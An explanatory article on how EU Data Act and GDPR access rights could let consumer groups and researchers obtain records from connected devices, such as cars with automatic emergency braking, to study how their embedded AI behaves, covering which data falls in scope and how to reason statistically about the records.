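# Using data access rights over connected devices to study how their AI behaves

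## What the right of access is and why evaluators might want it

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives the owners, renters and lessees of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A connected product is a device that collects data about its use or surroundings and can transmit it, such as a car, a thermostat or an insulin pump. The owner can keep the data or tell the manufacturer to send it to someone else, such as a repair shop, a university or a charity. The lawmakers seem to have been thinking mostly of repair shops, since the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, are largely about maintenance, competition and new services. But many connected products now contain an embedded AI system, which is software that turns inputs into classifications, predictions or actions, and the same right might let outsiders study how that software behaves in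 everyday use.

Suppose a car brakes hard by itself on a dry, empty motorway. The driver can see nothing ahead, and the dealer finds no fault. She goes to a consumer group, which wants to know whether other cars of that model do the same, how often, and in what conditions. The braking might happen under bridges, or it might have started with the last software update. Data from her car may help explain this one event, but the group can't tell from a single car whether it is part of a pattern.

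The manufacturer will have tested the braking system before selling it, perhaps well, but the group's question remains open, partly because tests cover a limited distance. Suppose the false braking happens on average once in 100,000 kilometres (an invented figure, like the others here). A test programme of 20,000 kilometres then has about an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The driver, at 12,000 kilometres a year, would wait about eight years for a second event. A fleet of 50,000 such cars covers 600 million kilometres a year and brakes falsely about 6,000 times. Longer tests would be more likely to catch the fault, but test engineers choose their situations in advance and can miss conditions that owners meet, such as dirt on the sensors or a bicycle rack on the back. A later software update can also change the behaviour that the engineers measured.

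Usually only the manufacturer can count those 6,000 events, because the cars report to its servers, while a garage or an insurer sees only a few cars at a time. The European Union acknowledged in recital 20 of the Data Act that manufacturers in many sectors determine, through technical design, what data their products generate and how anyone can reach it, "despite having no legal right to those data". The consumer group needs the owners' cooperation even if the manufacturer is willing to hand over the fleet's records. Article 4(14) forbids the manufacturer to pass non-personal product data to third parties for any purpose other than fulfilling its contract with the user, and Article 8(4) allows it to supply an outside recipient only when a user has asked.

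### How a request works

Under the Act, the user is the person or organisation that owns, rents or leases the connected product or receives its related service. A related service is a digital service, such as an app or cloud function, that the device needs to perform one of its functions or that adds to or changes those functions. One device can have several users. If a driver leases her car, she and the leasing company may both be users, but a friend who borrows it for a weekend probably is not.

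The data holder is the company that controls the data and must supply it on request. This is usually the manufacturer, but an owner whose car and charging app come from different firms has to ask each firm she has a contract with. Article 7 exempts most micro and small enterprises, so the owner of a start-up's home robot may find that no company is obliged to supply its data. The third party is anyone the user chooses to receive the data, and recital 33 lists research organisations and not-for-profits as possible recipients.

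An evaluator can start work before anyone files a request, because Article 3(2) requires the seller to describe the product's data before the buyer signs a contract. The seller must state the type, format and rough volume of data the product can generate, whether it can generate data continuously and in real time, whether it can store data on the device or on a remote server, any intended retention period, and how the user can retrieve the data. Recital 24 suggests providing this information through a stable web address or a QR code. If the manufacturer does this, the consumer group can look for signs that the car keeps useful braking data before recruiting any owners.

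The driver's next step depends on the age of her car. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Article 3(1) requires manufacturers to design products so that users can access the data by default, easily, securely and free of charge, and directly where relevant and technically feasible. This duty covers only products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, which excludes most cars on the road. In a car that is covered, the driver might copy her records from storage in the vehicle, or from a remote server, without asking anyone.

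For an older car she relies on Article 4. The data holder must give her the readily available data, which is the data it obtains, or can obtain, from the device or service without disproportionate effort, along with the metadata needed to interpret it. It must provide this without undue delay and free of charge, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and at the same quality as the data it has itself. A simple electronic request is enough where technically feasible. The data holder may ask only for the information it needs to verify that she is a user, and recital 21 envisages that requests will be granted automatically, without clearance by the manufacturer. The duty does not cover inferred data, which is new information that software works out from the sensor readings. This exclusion is awkward for anyone studying AI.

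Where relevant and technically feasible, the data holder must also supply the data continuously and in real time. Data holders need only follow a reasonable retention policy (recital 24), not store data indefinitely, so in the braking case a request filed months after the event may produce nothing. If the owners arrange a continuous feed in advance, the group will receive data on the next event as it happens.

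Under Article 5, the driver, or someone acting on her behalf, can instruct the data holder to send the data directly to the consumer group, at the same quality and in the same kind of format. This is free for her, but the group may have to pay. Between businesses, Articles 8 and 9 require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and let the data holder charge compensation that includes a margin. For small and medium-sized enterprises and not-for-profit research organisations, however, Article 9(4) caps the charge at the cost of making the data available, which includes formatting, transmission and storage but not collection. The data holder must explain its calculation in enough detail for the recipient to check it.

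A research organisation loses the cap if it has a partner or linked enterprise that is too big to count as small or medium-sized. A consumer association may not count as a research organisation, in which case it would have to qualify by its size. A cheaper option is for the driver to obtain the data herself under Article 4 and forward the file, which recital 30 expressly allows. This works for five cars, but with five hundred the group would depend on every driver remembering to do it each month, and would have to trust that none of them had edited the files.

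If the data holder and the group cannot agree on terms, either can go to a certified dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. The decision is binding only if both agreed to that beforehand, and either can still go to a national court. The data holder can also cite trade secrets as grounds for demanding confidentiality measures or, in exceptional circumstances, for refusing access.

### Acting through users, one or many

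The consumer group has no right of its own at any point in this procedure. A third party receives data only at a user's request and may process it only for the purposes agreed with that user. Under Recital 38, withdrawing should be as easy for the user as signing up. A study that relies on volunteers can therefore lose part of its sample partway through, for reasons unrelated to the cars.

An institute that buys a car becomes its user, with every right the driver has. This is probably the best arrangement for experiments, but it helps little in estimating how often a behaviour occurs, since a handful of cars will cover no more distance than a test programme does. Businesses that own fleets are more promising for that. A rental company with a thousand cars is also a user, and one agreement with it could replace a thousand separate ones. However, much of the data concerns the company's customers,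 and the company needs a legal basis under privacy law before it can request that part.

For privately owned cars, the group needs a way to pool requests. Article 5 makes this possible because a party acting on a user's behalf can submit the request. One suitable party is a data intermediation service, a type of business mentioned in the recitals and regulated under another EU law, the Data Governance Act of 2022. Such a service could collect a mandate from each owner, file the requests and combine the records it receives. Recital 33 describes a similar arrangement, in which intermediaries "could play an instrumental role in aggregating access to data" for large-scale analysis or machine learning, provided that users keep full control over whether to contribute their data. According to recital 26, intermediaries might also anonymise personal data.

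The law does not give the pool a collective right, though. Five hundred owners still need 500 separate requests, and the data holder can check that the person behind each request is a user. The intermediary saves work for the owners and for the researchers, who would otherwise have to reconcile the files themselves. Pooling also yields more evidence. At 12,000 kilometres each, 500 cars drive 6 million kilometres a year, and at the assumed rate the group would see about 60 false brakings where the single driver saw one. The group would have to be careful about who joins, because owners whose cars have already braked falsely are the most likely to volunteer, and a pool made up of them would exaggerate the rate.

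The consumer group can also pass the records on, for instance to a university department with better statisticians, if a contract with the user provides for it and the department respects any confidentiality measures the group agreed with the data holder. The European Commission designates the largest platform companies, including Alphabet and Apple, as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and Article 5(3) of the Data Act bars gatekeepers from receiving data through this right. They may not pay or otherwise induce users to request the data or accept it from users who already have it, and third parties may not give it to them. Recital 40 lets researchers process the data on a gatekeeper's cloud service, but this would not extend to a joint study in which the gatekeeper's own research laboratory needed to see the records.

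### The Data Act beside the GDPR

EU residents had rights to data about themselves before the Data Act, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A person can make an access request under Article 15 to get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 20 lets them receive some of that data in a reusable format and move it to another organisation. The Data Act leaves both rights intact, and data protection law prevails if it conflicts with the Act.

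| | Who may ask | For which data | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act, Articles 4 and 5 | The user, whether a person or an organisation | Readily available data from the device and its related service, personal or not, but not inferred data | The data holder, with most micro and small enterprises exempt |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person whom the data concerns | All personal data about that person, including inferences | Any organisation that decides why and how to process the data |
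| GDPR, Article 20 | The person whom the data concerns | Personal data which that person provided and which the organisation processes automatically, on the basis of consent or a contract | The same organisations, with direct transfer to another only where technically feasible |

In the braking case, the two laws differ mostly in who can use them and what data they cover. A rental company cannot make a GDPR access request because it is not a natural person, but it can use the Data Act for its whole fleet. A passenger has no contract for the car, so she is not a user under the Data Act, but she can make a GDPR access request if the manufacturer holds data about her. The driver can use both laws. She may have good reason to, because Article 15 of the GDPR can cover conclusions about her that the Data Act leaves out, though it does not cover records about the car that have no connection with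 a person.

Some lawyers doubt that rights of this kind put individuals in charge. In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that EU rules on access and portability still serve service providers and other companies that control data better than the people concerned, who end up negotiating with those companies for control. The paper covers developments only up to September 2024, a year before the Data Act applied, so it assesses the design of the rules, not how companies have responded to them. Its concern is personal autonomy rather than the auditing of devices, but an evaluator faces the same problem more acutely, because the company whose product is being examined also extracts and delivers the evidence.

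### A pending amendment

Both laws may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Data Omnibus, which would amend the Data Act and the GDPR. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wants to merge three other laws into a restructured Data Act and to redefine "personal data" in the GDPR. One of the three is the Data Governance Act, which regulates intermediaries, so the proposal could affect anyone planning a pool of owners. News coverage often confuses the proposal with an amendment to the EU's AI Act from the same package. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, the AI amendment has been in force since July 2026, while the data part is not yet law and any of it could still change.

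The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The position differs from the Commission's by keeping the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

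Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can begin only once the Parliament has a position too, and Rudl gave February 2027 as the expected date. *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* (Tar, 2026) describes an internal timetable with the same date, but for a vote in joint committee. The date now looks doubtful. On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. The federation is not a neutral observer, since it is lobbying for its own amendments, but a pause in December leaves little time for a vote in February.

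## Which records the law reaches: sensor data, actions and AI outputs

When the car in the braking case stopped on the empty motorway, it probably produced several kinds of data within a second. Its cameras took images, and its software may have labelled a shadow in them as a vehicle. A control unit sent a command to the brakes, and sensors measured the rising brake pressure and falling speed. The consumer group wants all of this data. Under the Data Act, it has a strong claim to the pressure and speed measurements and a weak claim to the label. Its claim to the images depends on how the manufacturer designed the car.

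### What counts as a device's data

Article 2 of the Data Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), defines data broadly as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information", including sound and video recordings. The right of access covers two kinds of data. Product data comes from the use of a connected product and is data that the manufacturer "designed to be retrievable" over a network, by cable or on the device itself. Related service data represents "the digitisation of user actions or of events related to the connected product". The user either records it intentionally or generates it as a by-product of an action while a company is providing the related service.

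Both kinds of data are broad. Recital 15 covers data that sensors generate automatically, data that embedded applications record about hardware faults, and data from a device in standby or switched off. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), a driver can also get data that the car receives from roadside sensors and traffic lights, if the data holder has access to it. That document is explanatory and does not count as the Commission's official position.

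When a user files a request, the data holder must provide only the data that is readily available. Under Article 2, this includes data that the holder "can lawfully obtain" without "disproportionate effort going beyond a simple operation", so a manufacturer does not escape the duty merely by choosing not to collect something. The European Commission's FAQ says that only data from after the Act began to apply is in scope, so the driver could not use the Act to obtain records of a false braking in the summer of 2025.

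Article 1(2)(a) excludes content from the access right. Recital 16 describes content as text, sound and video that copyright often protects and that companies sell in a different market from the devices that play it. The owner of a smart television therefore cannot demand a copy of the film she watched. Camera images are harder to classify, and the FAQ distinguishes them by their purpose. A photographer can ask the camera's manufacturer for timestamps, locations and battery levels, but in principle not for her photographs. The European Commission thinks images from a car camera that supports collision warning or emergency braking should be in scope, because they involve no creativity and nobody takes them for people to look at. Anyone studying a driving system would want these images, because they are its input.

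### Raw, pre-processed and derived data

Data that meets all these conditions can still fall outside the right if software has processed it too much. In recital 15 the lawmakers distinguish three levels of processing. Raw data consists of data points that a device generates automatically "without any further form of processing". Pre-processed data has been processed enough to be understandable and usable before anyone analyses it, typically by determining a physical quantity such as temperature, pressure, position or speed. Inferred or derived data is information that the company made "additional investments" to extract from raw or pre-processed data, particularly through proprietary, complex algorithms. For example, a wheel sensor's pulses are raw data, the speed that the car calculates from them is pre-processed data, and a driving-style score that software calculates from speed and braking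 is derived data.

The recital's one technical example of derived data is information from sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors using complex algorithms. Most driver-assistance systems and many household robots use sensor fusion, so the exclusion covers much of what an embedded AI system infers about its surroundings.

Where this rule sits in the Act may matter if a case reaches court. According to Hogan Lovells' *Decoding the EU Data Act*, the Parliament's draft put the distinction in Article 3(1), while the final text leaves it in a recital. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot override them, and the definition of product data in Article 2 contains no exception for derived data. A court could therefore read the exclusion narrowly, though it would be bold to ignore such a clear statement of the lawmakers' intent. The parties can also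 agree to set the exclusion aside. A rental company buying a thousand cars might be able to bargain for the object labels, which a single driver could not.

### The Commission's guidance on vehicles

The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025), published on the day the Act began to apply, is the most detailed official attempt to define which data the Act covers. It does not bind courts. The Commission writes that the guidance neither extends nor modifies the rights in the Act, that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation, and that the Commission itself may take a different position before that Court. It also warns against applying the guidance automatically to other industries, although Bird & Bird's *Navigating the Data Act* describes the examples as relevant beyond the car sector.

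The Commission presumes that all data from the use of a vehicle is in scope unless it is inferred or derived. The distinction depends on the kind of information the data represents. Pre-processed data may have been filtered, calibrated, corrected or aggregated, but it still reflects "real-world events or conditions as captured by vehicle sensors or systems". Derived data is "entirely 'new' information" that the data holder invested in creating. The Commission justifies this as a division of value in which manufacturers keep the results of their innovative processing, while users and third parties get the data that went into it so that they can develop products and services on an equal footing. The inputs therefore generally stay in scope even when the output is excluded.

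The Commission's examples of raw data include brake pressure, wheel speed, steering angle, "raw image or point cloud data directly from cameras and LiDAR sensors" (lidar measures distances with laser light), and radar signals "before application of object detection or tracking algorithms". It classes speed, acceleration and corrected location as pre-processed data. Its examples of derived data include "advanced driver-assistance systems data other than (activation) status data", under which it lists object detection and classification, trajectory predictions, risk assessment, "emergency braking", and "driving assistance commands such as lane keeping assist".

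Summaries tend to shorten that entry. Bird & Bird's, for instance, lists emergency braking among the excluded data but omits the exception for activation status. That exception could be very useful to the consumer group, but the Commission does not define "activation status". If it means whether emergency braking intervened at a given moment, the group can ask for a list of interventions with timestamps. If it means only whether the driver had the feature switched on, the group gets almost nothing. The Commission's other examples are automatic lights and wipers, anti-lock brakes and airbags, and they support both readings. Drivers cannot usually switch off anti-lock brakes, so a status for them would be of little use unless it showed when they intervened. Many drivers can switch off the passenger airbag, however, so its status might simply be on or off.

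Predictions are usually out of scope because they go beyond describing the vehicle's present state, but the Commission adds a qualification that could help evaluators. If a machine learning model predicts the fuel level from driving style and trip history, that prediction is derived data. But if the data holder also has a plain reading from a sensor in the tank, it must supply that reading, even if it is less accurate than the prediction.

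### How much processing is too much

It is still unclear whether complex processing alone can make data "derived". This matters for AI because a neural network can perform simple tasks, such as removing noise from a microphone signal or correcting a temperature reading. The output is still sound or temperature, but the method is complex and often proprietary.

In its vehicle guidance, the European Commission writes that complexity and the need to protect investment play no role in defining pre-processed data. It also writes that derived data must result from processing with "a certain complexity or ingenuity", and that adding, dividing or averaging never puts data out of scope, even when the result is a new insight. These statements are consistent if complexity is necessary but not sufficient to put data out of scope. On that reading, fuel consumption per 100 kilometres is in scope because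 the arithmetic is easy, and a cleaned-up temperature is in scope because it is still a temperature. An object label is out of scope because it takes complex processing to produce and is no longer the quantity the sensor measured.

The FAQ used to support this reading. In version 1.3, from September 2025, the European Commission wrote that complexity does not put data out of scope, and that the question is whether the result amounts to "new, value-added insights" of a different nature from the source data. Version 1.4, from January 2026, omits that sentence. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), which compares the two versions, calls the reason for the deletion and its legal consequences unclear. The Commission still describes the excluded data as "highly enriched" and refers to the recital's phrases about substantial modification and complex algorithms. It also explains that the Act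 should preserve incentives to invest in technologies that transform data, give additional insights, or "allow processes to take actions autonomously". The last phrase comes close to describing an embedded AI system, and a manufacturer could cite it to argue that the system's actions are protected as well as its conclusions.

Lawyers had already disagreed about what counts as derived data. *Drawing the line between data and information*, an article on the legal site Mondaq, treats complexity as the key distinction, on the ground that complex processing automatically indicates significant investment. Hogan Lovells goes further in one respect and counts any evaluation or categorisation as derived, such as when a farm robot measures soil pH and classes the soil as acidic or alkaline. That seems too strict under the later vehicle guidance, since comparing a number with a threshold takes no ingenuity.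 The firm sensibly adds that marketing an analysis as "powered by AI" is not enough to make it derived.

The European Commission may settle some of this. In *Implementation of the Data Act* (2026), it invited companies and authorities to a workshop on 26 January 2026 to gather views for guidelines on selected definitions. Until there is firmer guidance, a data holder can cite complexity as a reason to refuse to share a neural network's output, and if the device is a car, the user can cite the vehicle guidance in response.

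### How carmakers and the aftermarket read the line

The car industry set out its own interpretation three months before the Commission's guidance. The French industry platform PFA started the *Automotive Sector Interpretation Guide* (2025), and ACEA, the European carmakers' association, approved its fourth version. The guide agrees with the Commission on many examples, and several, including the stop/start system, a temperature the driver sets and the activation of sport mode, appear in very similar words in the Commission's later list of pre-processed data. The guide also explains that the activation status of automatic wipers shows whether the system turned them on without input from the user. If the Commission adopted this meaning along with the example, the status of emergency braking should also show when the system acted.

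PFA and its partners, however, treat data as derived unless it is raw or pre-processed, whereas the Commission treats data as in scope unless it is derived. They therefore disagree about borderline cases. Under the industry guide, compensating for a sensor's offset or enhancing an image produces derived data, but the Commission counts calibrated and corrected data as pre-processed. If a car keeps only a corrected version of its camera images, the consumer group could receive them on the Commission's reading but not on the carmakers'. The guide also states that only the data holder has the technical information to classify a particular data point. This is often true, and it makes a refusal hard for the group to challenge.

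Independent repairers, parts suppliers and service companies are together known as the aftermarket. According to the Italian trade fair Autopromotec, their position is that data meant to be accessible to the manufacturer must be accessible to the user's chosen third party with the same quality and timeliness, whether it is raw or already processed for use in applications. They do not expressly ask for object labels or risk scores, and repair shops probably have little use for them. A research group that wanted these outputs could not count on this much larger lobby to argue for access to them.

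The suppliers' association CLEPA approved the industry guide in June 2025 but then, in *Guidance on vehicle data brings fair competition closer*, welcomed the Commission's version as part of a group of independent service providers. At a later industry event, described in CLEPA's *EU aftermarket ecosystem calls for stronger guidance on Data Act*, Jens Knodel of the data marketplace Caruso reported from a field test that the amount of data still varies widely between manufacturers, who interpret the conditions differently. This makes brands harder to compare. One make of car may seem to brake falsely more often only because its manufacturer classifies more records as pre-processed.

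### Data that never leaves the component

Researchers cannot always make up for the exclusion of derived data by analysing the inputs themselves, because the inputs may also be unavailable. The right covers only data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable, and the Act does not oblige manufacturers to store data. Under recital 20, data is not readily available if the design does not provide for storing or transmitting it outside the component that generates it, or outside the product as a whole. Suppose the camera module in the braking case labels each image and then immediately deletes the image. The group could not obtain the image, which no longer exists, or the label, which is derived data. It would receive the brake pressure and the speed, but nothing showing how the software classified the shadow.

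Manufacturers have ordinary reasons not to keep all of a car's camera images. PFA and its partners estimate that a vehicle produces up to 500 gigabytes of data an hour, of which the cameras account for 20 to 40 megabits per second, or 9 to 18 gigabytes an hour. A driver who covers 12,000 kilometres a year at an assumed average of 40 kilometres an hour would drive for 300 hours and generate roughly 3 to 5 terabytes of images. A pool of 500 such cars would produce 500 times as much, and most of it would show nothing unusual. Privacy law can also require deletion. The industry guide cites EU rules under which systems that warn distracted drivers may continuously record and retain only the data they need to function, within a closed loop.

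In its vehicle guidance, the European Commission writes that data a car could transmit but does not "could nevertheless fall within the scope", depending on how complex and costly it would be to obtain. Only data that nobody can access, because the car deletes it immediately after processing, is clearly excluded. The carmakers take a narrower view and count data as readily available only if it is "already lawfully accessible to the data holder", which is hard to reconcile with the words "can lawfully obtain" in the Act.

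The FAQ has covered local processing since version 1.3, according to the law firm Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025). If a device processes data only locally and never transmits it, the duties in principle do not apply. A device that sends its conclusions to the manufacturer over a SIM card is different, because it evidently can transmit data. In that case, the European Commission writes, the data holder should consider proportionate ways of giving users the underlying raw or pre-processed data too. It suggests a parallel data stream, a temporary buffer, encrypted storage on the device, or retention for a limited time. A buffer holding the last 30 seconds before each emergency braking would serve the consumer group very well with a tiny fraction of the data volume. However, "should consider" is weak wording, the FAQ cannot create duties, and recital 20 supports the manufacturer's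 position.

The group may get more from data the manufacturer collects for its own purposes. If a company uploads camera clips to improve its software, it has obtained those clips, so they are readily available data and it must give them to the user at the same quality. The group can find out roughly what a company collects. In addition to the seller's description of the car's data, Article 3(3) requires the provider of a related service to tell customers the nature, estimated volume and collection frequency of the product data it expects to obtain. The manufacturer can change all this later, though. Recital 20 anticipates software updates that restrict access to data users could previously reach, and says only that users should be told. It also allows other EU or national laws to specify which product data must be accessible, and some laws require record-keeping, as the AI Act does for high-risk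 systems.

### Five devices

The table below applies the definitions to five devices, on the assumption that each record leaves the component that produced it. A record that never left would not be available. Records from devices other than cars, such as thermostats and insulin pumps, are classified by analogy with the Commission's guidance, which was written for vehicles.

| Device | Clearly in | Clearly out | Disputed |
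|---|---|---|---|
| Car with automatic emergency braking | Brake pressure, speed, raw camera images | Object label, predicted trajectory, risk assessment | When the system intervened; the command it sent to the brakes |
| Learning thermostat | Measured temperature, temperature the user sets, whether the heating is on | Forecast of energy use | Temperature the software chooses |
| Robot vacuum | Distance readings, bumper contacts, no-go zones the user draws | Objects the software recognises, such as a shoe | The map |
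| Automated insulin pump | Glucose reading, doses the patient enters, measured volume delivered | Predicted glucose level | Dose the software calculates |
| Voice assistant controlling a lamp | Command to the lamp, whether the lamp is on | Answer to a question unrelated to any device | Spoken confirmation, transcript of the request |

The dispute over the car's braking command comes from the Commission's own lists. They classify raw messages on the controller area network (CAN bus), the internal wiring that connects a car's control units, as raw data, but driving assistance commands as derived data. A request from the assistance system to the brakes may travel over the CAN bus, so the same message could be on both lists. The Commission would probably classify the message by what it represents, which would exclude the command, but a data holder would then have to filter the network traffic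 before handing it over.

A thermostat that learns when people are at home might decide by itself to lower the temperature to 17 degrees at night. The Commission treats data that control software uses as a parameter as pre-processed, "even if" it originates from an action by the user, and gives a temperature set by the user as an example. The wording suggests that parameters from other origins are also in scope. The manufacturer can object that the 17-degree setting expresses a prediction about when the household sleeps. If the learning takes place on a server, the definition of related service data is also an obstacle. It requires either an intentional recording by the user or a by-product of the user's action, and a temperature change made by software while everyone is asleep fits neither very well. The user could reply that the thermostat receives the new setting and acts on it, which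 would make the record product data.

The robot vacuum builds its map by combining laser distances with the rotation of its wheels to locate the walls and itself at the same time. This looks like the sensor fusion of recital 15, and the industry guide for cars lists occupancy grids, which are maps that mark each small square as free or blocked, among its derived data. But the map represents positions, and position is one of the physical quantities that the lawmakers name. The Commission also accepts matching a car's satellite position to a road map as pre-processing, because the result is only a more accurate location. The vacuum's map probably goes further, since the floor plan appears in none of the individual readings, so the manufacturer seems to have the better argument that the map is derived data. Excluding it would hamper research on how these robots navigate, because there is least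 reason to store the distance readings, while the map is often available in the owner's app.

Whether the law covers the insulin pump's delivery records depends largely on how the pump produces them. If a sensor measures the volume or flow, the record describes a physical quantity and is clearly in scope. If the pump only logs the dose its software calculated, without measuring what was delivered, the delivery log is also a log of the algorithm's outputs. Patients can also request the dose records under the GDPR, since the dose is personal data about them.

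The Act covers virtual assistants only insofar as they interact with a connected product or related service (Article 1(4)). It defines them as software that processes spoken or other requests and uses them to give access to services or control devices. Suppose someone asks for the hall lamp to go off and the bedroom lamp goes off instead. The command to the bedroom lamp is in scope, even if the assistant and the lamp come from different companies (recital 23). The recording of the request is probably in scope too, since it arises from the same interaction and is hardly a creative work. A researcher who has the command and the recording can see the mistake. A transcript would help show where it arose, but may be out of scope because turning speech into words takes a complex algorithm and arguably creates new information. The confirmation "the hall lamp is off" could be content, derived data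 or simply a status report.

Recital 23 excludes an answer about history or the weather because it has nothing to do with the lamp. If the device is a smart speaker, which is itself a connected product, one could argue that such answers do relate to its use, since people buy it to ask questions. The company could still argue that the answer is content, because it is text or sound for human consumption, or that it is derived data. Researchers studying what chatbots tell people will need other sources.

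### Is an action an event?

In the car, the thermostat and the pump, software chose an action and the device carried it out. An evaluator could argue that such actions are always recordable product data, whoever or whatever chose them. The Act defines data as a representation of acts and facts, and recital 15 describes the data as "the digitisation of user actions and events". A car braking is a physical event. A record of when the brakes engaged describes how the vehicle operated, which the Commission considers a common feature of pre-processed data. A bystander with a stopwatch could have recorded the same thing, so the record is not an inference even though an algorithm caused the braking.

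The example of automatic wipers supports this argument, since software decides when to start them and both the Commission and the carmakers treat the wipers' status as pre-processed data. When a remote service locks the doors or warms the cabin, for example, PFA and its partners even count records of the commands sent and the vehicle's responses as related service data.

Manufacturers can raise the serious objection that an AI system's action and its conclusion can be the same piece of information. When an insulin pump calculates a dose of 1.2 units and delivers 1.2 units, anyone with the delivery records has the algorithm's answers, and with enough matching glucose readings might learn to imitate the algorithm. If the exclusion protects the answer only until the device acts on it, it protects very little. The Commission's texts give this objection some support. Its list of derived data includes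 emergency braking, assistance commands and "data resulting from engine control algorithms", and its FAQ mentions autonomous action among the things worth protecting.

But applied fully, the objection would exclude too much. In a modern car, engine speed and throttle position also result from engine control algorithms, yet the Commission lists both as raw data. The Commission's lists are consistent only if the law covers measurements of what a device did and excludes the calculations or commands that came before them. The Commission treats the fuel gauge the same way, including the sensor reading and excluding the prediction. On this reading, the evaluator could obtain brake pressure, room temperature and measured insulin, while the manufacturer could withhold the risk assessment and any dose that the software calculated but never gave. It remains unclear whether the law covers a delivery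 that the pump logged but did not measure, though a court would probably hesitate to treat the amount of insulin in a patient's body as proprietary information.

This result is useful to the consumer group, but the group still has to tell the software's braking from the driver's, and brake pressure rises in much the same way for both. The group expects about 60 false brakings from 500 cars in a year, among many thousands of times the drivers braked themselves. To separate them, it needs either the position of the brake pedal or an activation status that shows when the system intervened.

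## What it means to reconstruct behaviour from records

Even with the pedal position, the consumer group still has to decide what it wants to claim. If it says it has reconstructed how the braking system behaves, it could mean that it knows what happened on the motorway that day, knows how often such cars brake for no reason, can predict when they will, or has found the fault in the software. These claims need different data, and records that settle one can be useless for another.

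### Four claims

An event claim describes one occasion, such as a car slowing from 120 to 70 km/h within two seconds while the driver's foot was off the brake and the lane ahead was empty. The group needs the car's records of those few seconds in the right order, preferably with an image of the road, but no records from other cars. A single contrary record, such as a brake pedal signal that rises before the brake pressure does, can refute the claim. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows how detailed such an account can be. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems, each with 20 seconds of road video and synchronised signals from the car. In one clip, the factory system is controlling the car as it approaches a slower vehicle. The car hardly slows until late, and then the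 driver brakes sharply. Under two standard formulas for how cars follow each other, applied to the same recorded distances and speeds, the car would have started braking earlier.

A frequency claim states how often an action occurs, such as one false braking per 100,000 kilometres. It requires a count of events and a measure of exposure, usually distance or time, that includes cars with no events. The claim fails if another representative set of cars has a clearly different rate, or if the count missed events.

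Complaints are a poor measure of how often a device behaves in a certain way. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into Teslas that slowed for no visible reason while cruise control or a more advanced assistance system was on. NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla 25,731, for about 695,000 cars. Complaints to NHTSA also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and the media coverage, so a rise in complaints need not mean that the cars braked more often.

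Complaints can still support a comparison. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks, 347 of which were reported for false emergency braking. Three versions of one braking system failed at similar rates, while a different system on the same models and model years had a significantly lower claim rate. Daimler says most false activations are very short and slow the truck by only five miles per hour, which few drivers would report, so the true rates are probably much higher than the claim rates. The comparison also doesn't explain why the two systems differ.

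A response claim states what the system does in a given situation, for example that it brakes in one of every twenty passes when the sun is low. To make such a claim, the group needs the software version and records of the situation both when the system acted and when it did not. New records of the same situation and version can refute the claim if the system acts much more or less often than the claim states.

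A mechanism claim is about what inside the system causes its behaviour, for example that its object detector mistakes shadows for vehicles. Records of ordinary use can refute such a claim. If the car brakes just as often on overcast days, shadows cannot be the main cause. But records rarely prove one, because many faults would produce the same braking. Wang and Zhou faced this problem when they studied 323 cases in which a car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared there late, or did not match them. This is a strong hint about what went wrong, but without the system's internal states, the researchers could not tell whether the sensor, the tracking software or the manufacturer's controller was at fault.

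### Bridges, sunlight and a misleading average

The response claim is the most useful of the four for judging safety, and it is easy to get wrong. It can be written as a probability:

P(action | situation, software version)

A device's behaviour is the share of occasions on which a particular version of its software takes a particular action in a particular situation. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) defines a driving policy in much the same way, as a function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The researchers work at comma.ai, which makes the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot. Part of their system uses the last two seconds of driving, so a snapshot would not fully describe its situation. A thermostat that learns a household's habits depends on weeks of history.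 Two thermostats with the same software can therefore act differently on the same cold evening, so for such a device "version" has to include whatever it has learned from its owner.

Behaviour reconstructed from records may have to be described with probabilities even when the software is deterministic, because the records can leave out some of its inputs. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) treats an insulin-dosing controller from the University of Virginia as a deterministic function, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Someone who saw only the glucose readings would find different doses for the same reading, because the controller also has other inputs. The more of the situation a log leaves out, the more erratic the system appears. If a missing factor is correlated with a recorded one, researchers can also mistake the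 effect of the missing factor for an effect of the recorded one.

Suppose the consumer group suspects that bridges cause false braking. It compares 1,000 passes near bridges with 1,000 on open road, all with the same software version. The car brakes falsely 42 times near bridges and 14 times on open road, so bridges seem to triple the risk. (These rates are far higher than any real car's, to keep the numbers simple.) Then someone thinks of splitting the passes by the height of the sun.

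| | Near bridges | Open road |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 40 of 800 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Midday | 2 of 200 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| All passes | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |

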